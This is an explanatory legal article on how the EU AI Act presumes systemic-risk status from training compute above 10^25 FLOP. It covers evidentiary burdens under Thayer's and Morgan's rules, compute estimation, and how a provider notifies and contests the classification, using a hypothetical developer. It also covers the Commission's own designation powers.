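# Rebuttable presumptions and the burden of proof in designating AI models by training compute

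## Presumptions, burdens of proof and training compute

A training-compute presumption is a legal rule under which a regulator infers an AI model's capabilities from the amount of computation used to train it. Above a fixed threshold, the law presumes that the model is highly capable and attaches stricter duties to it, though the developer may try to show that the model does not belong in the strict class. The main example is in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on AI systems and the models inside them. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetical steps such as additions or multiplications.

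The rule applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into many systems. If such a model's training compute exceeds the threshold, the Act presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act classifies a model with these capabilities as one "with systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

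### Presumptions, fixed rules and indicators

A presumption links a basic fact to a presumed fact. Once someone establishes the basic fact, the decision-maker takes the presumed fact as true without direct proof. *Michigan Rule of Evidence 301, I Presume* (Benson, 2008) suggests thinking of a presumption as a mandatory inference. Jurors who believe A and B are ordinarily free to conclude C or not, but when a presumption applies, jurors who accept the basic fact must also accept the presumed fact unless contrary evidence has rebutted it.

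In the AI Act, the basic fact is training compute above 10^25 FLOP and the presumed fact is high-impact capabilities. In the Act's preamble, however, the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* presumes that the model is one "with systemic risks", which is the legal consequence rather than the capability. The difference matters to a developer that admits its model is among the most advanced but denies that it is dangerous.

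Under a conclusive rule, the Act would put every model above 10^25 FLOP into the strict class. Evidence about capabilities would be irrelevant, and the only possible dispute would be over the FLOP count. Lawyers sometimes call this a conclusive presumption, but it is an ordinary rule of law with compute as its test.

An indicator is weaker than either, and the Commission uses one at an earlier stage, to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind providers, the indicator is training compute above 10^23 FLOP together with an ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets this criterion but is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A model trained with less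 than 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose. The Commission calls the criterion "not an absolute rule" on its *General FAQ* page. The lower figure is therefore one consideration in judging an individual model, whereas the higher figure decides the matter if the provider (whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name) offers nothing in reply.

### Who must prove what

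The usual classroom example, a posted letter, is enough to separate the concepts. Suppose a tenant says she mailed a notice ending her lease and the landlord says he never received it. American courts presume that a properly addressed, stamped and mailed letter arrived. Thompson (1976), in *Presumptions and the New Rules of Evidence in Minnesota*, says this presumption probably exists because delivery is hard to prove and the postal service usually delivers.

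"Burden of proof" here covers both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for a point to be considered. If the tenant has this burden on delivery and offers nothing, the judge decides the point against her and the jury never considers it. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the jury remains unconvinced after hearing all the evidence. The burden of production can pass back and forth during a trial as each side presents evidence. The burden of persuasion generally stays with the party that had it at the start, and it matters only after both sides have finished presenting evidence.

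The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be for the party with the burden to succeed. In most American civil cases the standard is a "preponderance of the evidence", which means more probable than not. "Clear and convincing evidence" is a higher standard, so a tenant whose story the jury thinks slightly more likely than the landlord's wins under the first standard but loses under the second. The burden of production has a lower standard. Benson reports that Michigan courts require "substantial" evidence to meet a presumption, which is more than a scintilla and may be less than a preponderance.

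If the tenant proves the mailing and the landlord offers no evidence about delivery, the law treats the letter as having arrived. The landlord may instead dispute the basic fact, with evidence that nobody mailed the letter. The judge then tells the jurors that if they find the tenant mailed it, they must also find that it arrived. Similarly, an AI developer can dispute the count of operations, or accept the count and dispute the capability. The hard case is when the landlord accepts the mailing but testifies that the letter never arrived.

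### What rebuttal evidence does: Thayer and Morgan

James Bradley Thayer, a Harvard law professor, held in 1898 that a presumption regulates only the burden of production. Once the landlord produces adequate evidence of non-delivery, the presumption disappears from the case, which is why lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory. The jury does not hear about the presumption. Jurors may still treat the mailing as ordinary evidence of delivery, but the tenant has to persuade them, because she had that burden from the start.

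Edmund Morgan, who taught at Harvard a generation later, thought Thayer's rule gave presumptions too little weight. He argued that legislators and courts create presumptions for reasons of policy, fairness or convenience, and that it is unwise to let sometimes flimsy evidence override those reasons. In his view both burdens pass to the opponent, so the landlord must persuade the jury that non-delivery is more probable than delivery. If the jurors end up evenly divided, the tenant loses under Thayer's rule and wins under Morgan's.

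American lawmakers have adopted both Morgan's approach and Thayer's at different times. Thompson recounts that the committee that drafted the Federal Rules of Evidence chose Morgan's. The House of Representatives replaced it with a compromise in which the presumption counted as evidence, and critics objected that no juror can weigh a rule of law against sworn testimony. The Senate's version, which followed Thayer, prevailed and took effect in 1975. Under the current wording of *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the party facing a presumption has the burden of producing evidence to rebut it, while the burden of persuasion "remains on the party who had it originally". Michigan moved from Thayer's rule to a modified form of Morgan's in 1965 and returned to Thayer's in 1985.

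Thompson prefers the Thayer rule mainly because it is workable. Under Morgan's rule, if both mailing and delivery are in dispute, the judge must tell the jury that the tenant bears the burden of proving mailing and that, if she succeeds, the landlord bears the burden of disproving delivery. Thompson doubts that jurors would fully understand this. He also concedes that Thayer's rule may weaken the policy behind the presumption.

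Some drafters tried to sort presumptions by purpose. The Uniform Rules of 1953 shifted the burden of persuasion for presumptions based on probability and only the burden of production for those based on social policy, while California did the reverse. The compute presumption would fit awkwardly under either scheme, because it rests partly on a correlation between compute and capability and partly on a policy of bringing powerful models under supervision early.

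This American doctrine does not bind the European Commission, which decides without a jury and applies EU law. The distinction is still useful because a provider with respectable but inconclusive test results could succeed under a Thayer-like reading and fail under a Morgan-like one. The Commission's guidelines place on the provider "the burden of adducing evidence" against the presumption. Taken alone, those words describe a burden of production and do not settle who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

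### Counting training compute

A developer trains a model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output. For language models, the data is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total number of operations performed during training. It is a quantity, like kilometres travelled, not a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100 processor, which has a peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second and at that rate performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 such processors running at their peak rate, and real training runs fall well short of the peak.

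For the main training run of a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four.

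A "dense" model uses every parameter for every token, while a "mixture-of-experts" model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so its N is much smaller than its total parameter count. The table applies the formula to Meta's dense model Llama 3.1 405B, the Chinese mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3, and a hypothetical dense model with 70 billion parameters. The inputs for the first two are the commonly cited figures.

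| Model | Active parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Estimated compute | Against 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 times the threshold |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | about a third of it |
| Dense 70-billion model | 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | just over |

The DeepSeek result depends on which parameters one counts. The model's total is usually given as 671 billion, and with that figure the formula yields about 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The Commission's guidelines define the parameter count in this formula as the total, but they offer the formula only for some large dense models, where the total and active counts are the same. Their more general method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, which suggests using the active count. *Collection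 of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists complex architectures among the difficulties in estimating compute and calls for standardised methods.

Providers can also estimate compute from hardware use, multiplying the number of processors by the time in use, the peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved. In one of the Commission's worked examples, 370,000 processor-hours on NVIDIA H100s at 50% utilisation come to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Whatever the method, the Commission accepts an estimate that the provider judges accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not move Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3 across the threshold. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a margin of 30% on either side of the threshold runs from about 17 to 31 trillion training tokens.

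The legal total is cumulative, so it also includes compute used outside the main training run, such as for fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and for generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The total excludes compute used for safety evaluations and for training a "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate (a technique called distillation).

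Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in the main training run. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measured only that run, that fine-tuning usually adds around 1% (14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model), and that measuring compute repeatedly is impractical. Those percentages describe models up to 2024. Even small additions can matter near the threshold, since a dense 70-billion-parameter model trained on 23 trillion tokens would cross it with 3.5% more compute.

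### Why legislators chose compute

The Act is concerned with a model's capabilities, which are difficult to observe in time. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities only after it is on the market. The recital calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" given the state of the art when the Act entered into force, which is a more modest claim than the threshold might suggest. The reasoning resembles that behind the mailed letter, where one fact is hard to prove but another that usually accompanies it is easy to prove.

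Training compute combines the size of a model and the quantity of its training data in one figure, which the Commission regards as reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate. A large training run requires a company to reserve computing resources in advance, so the company can tell whether it will pass the threshold before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold applies mostly to well-funded developers rather than small ones.

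Heim and Koessler add that compute has two advantages for enforcement. Outside parties such as cloud companies can check a developer's usage without learning its trade secrets, and a developer that cuts compute to escape the rule will generally end up with a weaker model. But they call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They conclude that regulators should use it as an initial filter to select models for closer scrutiny, and may impose precautionary measures based on compute alone only if they can lift those measures later if they prove unnecessary. This amounts to an argument for making the presumption rebuttable.

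### The duties that follow

Article 55 of the Act gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four duties, according to the Commission's FAQ. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 114*, the legislators wanted this evaluation done above all before the model first reaches the market. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks for as long as the model is in use. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, and where appropriate to national authorities. It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, a duty that extends to accidental leaks and theft of the model in the AI Act Service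 Desk's *Recital 115*. These duties add to the documentation and copyright duties that apply to general-purpose models generally, and a provider that releases a systemic-risk model as open source loses the exemptions it would otherwise have.

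## How a provider notifies and contests classification under the EU AI Act

A model can enter the AI Act's systemic-risk class either automatically, because it has high-impact capabilities (Article 51(1)(a)), or because the European Commission designates it (Article 51(1)(b)). The compute presumption in Article 51(2) applies to the automatic route.

Article 51(1)(a) calls for an evaluation using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including indicators and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). The Act leaves it to the Commission to specify these tools in delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission had adopted none when it published its guidelines in July 2025, so in practice a provider counts training operations to determine whether its model is in the class.

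Classification does not require a Commission decision, so the provider's duties begin once its model meets the condition, even if the Commission does not know the model exists. In the notification, the provider tells the Commission that the model has met the condition or soon will. The notification is also the provider's chance to object to the classification.

### From estimate to notification

Suppose a company, Alder, plans to train a dense model with 150 billion parameters on 21 trillion tokens. The main run will use about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, by the formula 6 × N × D. Alder expects to use another 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP on fine-tuning and generating data for it, for a cumulative total of 2.0 × 10^25, twice the threshold. If the true figure were 30% lower, the largest error the Commission tolerates, it would still exceed the threshold at 1.4 × 10^25.

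Alder finishes this estimate on 1 March 2027 and plans to start training on 1 April. The European Commission expects providers to make the estimate before the large pre-training run, the main run that builds a model's general abilities. Providers can do this because they reserve computing resources in advance, according to *Recital 112* of the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

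Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*). Alder has known since 1 March, so it must file by 15 March, before it has trained anything. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets "known" slightly more broadly, saying that notification may be due once the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold, which can be before the provider is certain.

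A company that estimates its training compute at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would not have to notify the Commission yet. The true figure could be above the threshold, given the margin of error, but the guidelines base the duty to notify on the estimate. The company must keep monitoring its compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. The Commission treats further training by the same provider as part of the same model's life, so fine-tuning after release could bring the total above the threshold and start the two-week notification period.

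The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. For a compute-based notification, the European Commission asks for the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures and a description of the method, including any approximations. Alder therefore reports 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP and explains its formula, its inputs and its allowance for fine-tuning. It must file through EU SEND, the secure platform named in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Alder thus has to prove the basic fact against its own interest. If it did not notify the Commission, the Commission could designate the model anyway and fine Alder for failing to notify.

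Early notice has a regulatory purpose besides proof. According to Recital 112, it helps the AI Office anticipate releases and lets providers start talking to the office early. The recital describes notice as especially important for models that a company plans to release as open source, since the provider may find it harder to take the necessary measures after release.

Notification before training fits poorly with the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which seems to include models in training. Article 52(1) deals with this problem for notification, by expressly covering a threshold that the provider knows it will cross, but not for the other duties. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with the consultation draft, notes that the AI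 Office had promised to clarify how obligations apply during development, but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation.

### Two grounds for rebuttal

Article 52(2) lets a provider send arguments with its notification, but its wording is narrower than one would expect for a rebuttable presumption. It applies to a model that "meets the condition" in Article 51(1)(a), meaning a model with high-impact capabilities, and allows the provider to argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. On a literal reading, the provider can dispute only the risk, and the procedure has no obvious place for an argument that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

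The EU AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot present systemic risks. The European Commission's guidelines therefore treat a lack of high-impact capabilities as a suitable argument from a provider that thinks the presumption is not well founded for its model. This reading is generous to providers, but without it the word "presumed" in Article 51(2) would mean very little, since nobody could contest the presumed fact.

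A provider can also accept that its model is among the most advanced but deny that it presents systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges this possibility in its guidelines, and its FAQ refers to models that present no systemic risks "for other reasons", but neither document gives an example. The argument is difficult to make because, in Recital 111, the legislators treat high-impact capabilities as enough for a model to count as presenting systemic risks.

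A provider's best argument comes from the definition of systemic risk. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to interests such as public health, security or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the model. A provider that licenses a very capable model to a handful of laboratories could argue that harm from it would not spread in this way. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) offers some support. It notes that research on financial crises traces systemic risk to interactions between institutions, and it warns that a compute rule may catch expensive models with little integration into society while missing smaller ones embedded in critical infrastructure. However, the paper criticizes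 the law's design and proposes a broader view of systemic risk. It does not establish that Article 52(2) already exempts a powerful model with few users.

The Commission could also reply that limited licensing is a safety measure. The guidelines rule out the argument that a model presents no systemic risk because of mitigations the provider has applied or plans to apply. In the Commission's view, the model still poses the risks, and the provider must continue to assess and mitigate them. The provider can count the same mitigations towards its duties under Article 55.

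This position follows from the purpose of classification, which is to impose a duty to mitigate. If good mitigations took a model out of the strict class, the provider would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to maintain them and could drop the safeguards that had justified the model's removal. Some safeguards are also easy to remove, particularly from an open-source model that anyone can retrain. The objection is that Article 52(2) does not mention mitigations, and that a provider with excellent safeguards gets the same classification as one with none. This objection is weaker because the provider with excellent safeguards will have less work left to do once its model is classified.

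Some measures could be described either as mitigations, which the guidelines exclude, or as limits on what the model can do. For example, a developer might remove dangerous biology from the training data so that the model never learns it. The guidelines list data curation among the facts relevant to capability, which favours treating this as a limit. But a gap in biology would not show that the model is less capable overall than the most advanced models.

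### Arguing from forecasts

Alder argues that its model will lack high-impact capabilities, but on 15 March it has no model to test. The European Commission therefore asks for the information available at the time about achieved or anticipated capabilities, and accepts forecast benchmark results, for example from a scaling analysis. In a scaling analysis, a developer trains several small models by the same method, records their scores, and extends the trend to the planned model.

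Suppose Alder has trained five small models, the largest with 10^24 FLOP. Extrapolating from their results gives a predicted score of 64% on a demanding reasoning test, with a plausible range of 57% to 71%. The best model on record scores 88%. Alder sends these figures with similar results from several other tests. It explains that it uses ordinary methods and that the leading developers have moved on to much larger training runs.

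The forecast's obvious weakness is that it extends the trend by a factor of 20 in compute. Fine-tuning and access to tools may also lift the finished model above the trend. To help it assess these problems, the Commission "strongly" advises providers to add any other information that bears on capability, such as the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, the training techniques, the kinds of input and output, the expected tool use and the expected context length (how much material the model can take in at once). Providers are not obliged to follow this advice, but if they ignore it, the Commission is left with a forecast it cannot check and a compute figure that counts against them.

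Alder would have much better evidence in August, when its model is finished. But Article 52(2) requires a provider to present any arguments against classification with its notification, and the Act does not provide for a second submission at the end of training. A provider therefore has to contest the presumption when its evidence is weakest. A company that discovers late, perhaps during fine-tuning, that it will cross the threshold is better placed to rebut the presumption than one that planned carefully from the start, because it already has a model to test.

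### The Commission's decision

If the Commission finds Alder's forecast unconvincing, it must let Alder respond before rejecting its arguments, under the right to be heard in Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission has committed to sending the provider a draft decision in advance and giving it access to the file, subject to confidentiality and business secrets. The final decision must give reasons, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

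In its draft, the Commission might cite the size of Alder's run, because it takes into account how far a model exceeds the threshold. It might also object that Alder forecast the model's performance without tools. Alder might reply with new tests in which the largest of its small models used a search engine and ran its own code, and gained only three percentage points. This right of reply partly solves the timing problem, since a provider may have new results by then, though the Commission controls when the draft arrives.

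Presenting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a). According to the Commission's FAQ, for a model above the threshold, this is when it reached the threshold, not when the provider filed its earlier notification. If Alder trains at a steady rate from 1 April to 31 July, it passes 10^25 FLOP in early June, a little over halfway through. From then on, it has to treat the model as a systemic-risk model, even while its arguments are pending. If it neglects the duties because it expects to win, and then loses, it will have been in breach since June. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers for such breaches up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

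An acceptance takes effect only when the Commission informs the provider. Until then, the provider owes the duties, even for a model that the Commission later finds did not belong in the class. If Alder received an acceptance in September, it would still have owed the duties from June to September.

The Act gives Alder two weeks to notify the Commission but sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, and the guidelines do not add one. If the Commission does not answer, the model stays in the class. Article 41 of the Charter requires EU institutions to handle a person's affairs within a reasonable time, but a provider cannot plan a release around that. If the Commission accepted Alder's arguments before early June, Alder would presumably avoid the strict regime altogether. By December, it might already have paid for the evaluations and security measures it was trying to avoid.

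An acceptance is also conditional. The European Commission will require the provider to notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or are going to, or if the provider learns that the information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Suppose in November Alder uses another 3 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and its model's score on the reasoning test rises from 64% to 84%. Alder has to report this, and the Commission may turn the acceptance into a rejection. The acceptance does not lapse automatically, so the model stays outside the class until the Commission acts. The Commission can also later designate the model based on other criteria.

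### How convincing the arguments must be

Article 52(2) requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the test is whether the provider has presented sufficiently substantiated arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, a phrase taken from the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms. This test is less demanding than the Act's in that the provider need only cast doubt on the presumption, not establish that the model presents no systemic risks. However, it is more demanding in that the doubt must be manifest, a word that does not appear in Article 52.

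The difference shows when the evidence is mixed. Suppose the officials who read Alder's file think the model is as likely as not to match the most advanced ones. Under the Act's wording Alder loses, because it has not demonstrated that its model falls short of them. Article 52(3) supports this reading, since it requires the Commission to reject the arguments of a provider that "was not able to demonstrate" its case. This is Morgan's rule in the American debate, which puts the burden of persuasion on the party facing the presumption. The guidelines leave more room for dispute, because evenly balanced evidence calls the presumption into question, but a doubt that emerges only after long weighing is hard to call manifest.

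If the officials instead think the model is 70% likely to fall short, Alder should win under an ordinary more-probable-than-not standard but could still lose under a strict reading of "manifestly". The Act does not name a standard of proof, so a court would have to decide which applies.

The word "exceptionally" in Article 52(2) gives the Commission only weak support for the stricter word "manifestly". It suggests that the legislators expected few rebuttals to succeed, but it describes how rare such models should be, not how clear the evidence about any one of them must be. The support weakens further as models above the threshold become common. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a provider whose rebuttal failed because of "manifestly" could argue that the Commission had applied a test the legislators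 did not enact.

Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject a provider's arguments when they are not sufficiently substantiated *and* the provider has not demonstrated its case. This leaves a small gap for arguments that are well substantiated but still fail to demonstrate the case. The sensible reading is that the Commission may reject these too, because Article 52(2) makes demonstration the purpose of the arguments. The drafters could have made this clear by writing "or" instead of "and".

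### A moving standard and an unclear exit

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the level required rises as those models improve. The European Commission confirms that it does not consider this level fixed. Alder's forecast score of 64% might have been the highest of any model a few years earlier. But the compute threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission amends it. As the most advanced models improve, more models will exceed the threshold without coming close to them in capability, and more providers will have a plausible case for rebuttal.

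Two points about the comparison remain open. The Commission says it will assess whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". Alder notifies in March but will not finish its model until August, when the best score may have risen from 88% to 93%. If the Commission compares Alder's forecast with the March leaders, Alder cannot rely on progress that others make between March and August. The guidelines also do not specify how many models count as "the most advanced", or whether a model must match them in every area. A model that trails the leaders in mathematics but equals them in virology might or might not count as one of the most advanced.

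Because the standard moves, a model near the frontier in 2027 may be unremarkable by 2029, and its provider will then want to leave the class. Article 52(5) lets a provider request reassessment, with new reasons, no earlier than six months after the Commission's decision, but only for models the Commission has designated under Article 52(4). A model classified through the compute presumption has no designation to reassess. This is true even after a failed rebuttal, because Article 52(3) then provides that the model "shall be considered" a systemic-risk model, without using the word designation. Recital 111 likewise mentions reassessment only for designated models.

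The presumption continues to apply to a model whose capabilities have dropped below the current frontier, because cumulative compute never goes down. A provider in this position could argue that its model no longer meets Article 51(1)(a), but the opportunity to rebut the presumption came with the original notification. The provider would do better to ask the Commission to apply Article 52(5) by analogy, since it seems perverse that leaving the class should be harder for a model that entered by exceeding the compute threshold than for one the Commission examined individually. However, this would go beyond the words of the Act, and the provider has no assurance that the Commission would agree, as the guidelines describe the reassessment procedure only for models designated under Article 52(4). The Commission could also release older models by raising the threshold, but this would release every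 model between the old threshold and the new one.

### Capable models below the threshold

A model above the compute threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but a model below it can have them too. If a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP matches the most advanced models, Article 51(1)(a) classifies it as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and its provider owes the same duties as Alder.

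It is less clear whether that provider must notify. Article 52(1) requires notification whenever a model "meets the condition" in Article 51(1)(a), and this model does. But in two footnotes to the guidelines, the European Commission recognises only two triggers unless a delegated act adds others: reaching the 10^25 threshold, and modifying another company's high-impact model using more than a set amount of compute. A model that reaches the frontier with less compute through better methods meets neither.

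The texts conflict on this point. Recital 112 supports the narrow reading in the footnotes, because it ties the notification duty to requirements "that lead to the presumption", and capability itself does not lead to a presumption of capability. Article 52(1) supports the broader duty, and an article prevails over a recital. The European Commission's non-binding summary of Article 52 also applies the duty when a model meets "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities". The narrow reading is still more practical, because a provider can count its training operations, but without official benchmarks it cannot tell when its model matched the most capable models or, therefore, when the two-week notification period began.

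A drawback of the practical reading is that the provider of an efficient frontier model has to judge its own status against an undefined standard, and has little reason to judge strictly. It also has no notification to which it could attach arguments, so it cannot use Article 52(2) to get a ruling. The Commission cannot rely on the presumption and would have to establish the model's capabilities itself. Below the threshold, the Commission therefore bears the burden of proof that Alder bears in its own case, even though the legal test is the same.

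### How the wording arose

The text dates from the last weeks of 2023. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not regulate models as such. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the political agreement, the member states' governments, in the Council, concentrated on high-risk uses in their position of December 2022, while the European Parliament in June 2023 asked for duties on all "foundation models", then the usual name for large models that others build on. On 10 November 2023 Germany, France and Italy strongly opposed the Parliament's approach, and the future of the whole Act became uncertain, according to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*.

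A tiered system, with stricter rules for "high-impact" models, broke the deadlock. Spain, which held the Council presidency, favoured such a system, while the three objecting governments preferred codes of conduct. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that negotiators reached a provisional deal on foundation models in a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December, and that the deal was close to a compromise the Commission had proposed.

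Negotiators began considering a compute threshold late. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, they discussed values from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP before settling on 10^25. A prominent paper of July 2023 had suggested 10^26 as a simple threshold for identifying models that might be dangerous. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* finds it unclear how the lower number relates to that suggestion, or whether "high-impact" and "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities are the same thing. It also criticises the Act's definitions of systemic risk and high-impact capabilities as circular, because each relies on the other, and predicts that this will encourage providers to use their right of rebuttal.

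Negotiators may have added the right to contest classification in the final hours. On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) passed on a press report of a compromise document with "automatic categorisation" of models above 10^25, and its excerpt does not mention any way to contest the result. The political agreement of 8 December did include one, though the journalists may have left it out of the earlier report. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares the right to the Digital Markets Act and contrasts it with the Digital Services Act, under which a large online platform has to go to court to dispute its designation. It suggests that legislators may have included the right because they knew little about the systemic risks peculiar to very capable models.

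The procedure changed very little after the provisional agreement. Algolia's *Article 52b*, an unofficial copy based on that agreement, already has the two-week deadline, the phrase "sufficiently substantiated arguments", the "and" in the rejection clause and the reassessment procedure limited to designated models. One difference is that a request for reassessment now needs "detailed" reasons rather than "concrete" ones.

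The Commission later added detail to the procedure in its final guidelines. Orrick notes that the draft released for public consultation in spring 2025 did not address notification in detail, and that the final version expanded the explanation of how providers may contest classification. Companies therefore had little opportunity to comment on the "manifestly" test before the Commission adopted it.

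Legislators amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has applied since 27 July. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent and extended reliefs for small companies to somewhat larger ones. The Commission's consolidated copy of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus added or amended, and Articles 51 and 52 have no such marks.

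## How the European Commission can designate a model itself

When the Commission designates a model itself, it has to justify placing the model in the systemic-risk class, whereas a provider that contests the compute presumption has to explain why its model does not belong there. The Commission can designate a model in two ways under Article 52 of the AI Act, and one requires it to prove much more than the other.

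### Two routes and two starting dates

Under Article 52(1), the European Commission may designate a model whose provider broke the duty to notify. Paragraph 45 of the Commission's guidelines limits this route to models that also have high-impact capabilities, the condition in Article 51(1)(a). Such a model is already classified by law as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, so the designation only confirms its status. Under Article 52(4), the Commission may add a model to this class if it concludes, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities.

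A provider's duties start at different times depending on whether the Commission designates its model under Article 52(1) or Article 52(4). Suppose that Alder, the company whose model passes 10^25 FLOP in early June 2027, never notifies the Commission, and that the Commission designates the model under Article 52(1) in February 2028. The duties apply from June 2027, so Alder may have been in breach for eight months, and the Commission can also fine it for failing to notify. On the same day, the Commission designates another company's model under Article 52(4). That company, Birch, trained its model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Its systemic-risk duties apply from the day the Commission informs it of the decision, and apply earlier only if the Commission can show that the model already matched the most advanced ones. This difference seems fair, since Alder could count its operations but Birch could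 not know how officials would weigh a list of criteria.

To designate Alder's model, the Commission has to prove only the basic fact that its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can estimate the compute from the numbers of parameters and tokens. The model is then presumed to have high-impact capabilities. It is less clear whether Alder can still rebut that presumption, and the guidelines do not address the point. Article 52(2) lets a provider present arguments with its notification, and Alder did not send one. But a strict reading would make the presumption conclusive as a penalty for failing to notify, which is already punishable by a fine under the Act. The better view is that Alder can make its arguments when the Commission hears it before deciding, and bears the same burden it would have had in a notification.

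The wording of Article 52(1) is wider than the guidelines suggest. In the European Commission's online copy, it covers any model "presenting systemic risks" that the Commission has not been notified of, and does not mention a breach. Read alone, it might allow the Commission to designate Birch's model without using Annex XIII. The guidelines rule this out in practice, which also protects Birch from backdated duties.

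### The Annex XIII criteria

To designate a model under Article 51(1)(b), as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, the Commission must find that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 instead compares the model with the capabilities or impact "captured by the set threshold". A model that equals an ordinary 10^25 FLOP model but is far behind the leading models would therefore meet the recital's test but not the article's. The article prevails over the recital, and the difference between the two tests grows as the leading models improve.

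The criteria in Annex XIII, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, begin with the model's size, data and compute. The later ones cover what the model can do and who uses it. The table adds the evidence each criterion would need.

| Criterion | Evidence needed | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | A count from the finished model | The provider, or anyone if the weights are public |
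| (b) Quality or size of the data set | Token counts, and records of sources and filtering | The provider |
| (c) Training compute, or its estimated cost, time or energy use | Hardware records, invoices, or an estimate from parameters and tokens | The provider and, in part, its cloud supplier |
| (d) Kinds of input and output | Documentation and a trial of the model | Anyone with access |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Test results, including tests with tools attached | Anyone with access can run tests, but the provider can run more |
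| (f) Impact on the EU market due to reach | The number of registered business users established in the EU | The provider and companies that host the model |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Account records for the particular model | The provider and companies that host the model |

The Annex does not assign weights to its criteria. According to the AI Act Service Desk's copy of Recital 111, the Commission should make an "overall assessment", so it need not show that a model scores highly on every criterion. The Commission states in its FAQ that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive", so a single criterion may be enough. The Commission can also specify and update the criteria by delegated act.

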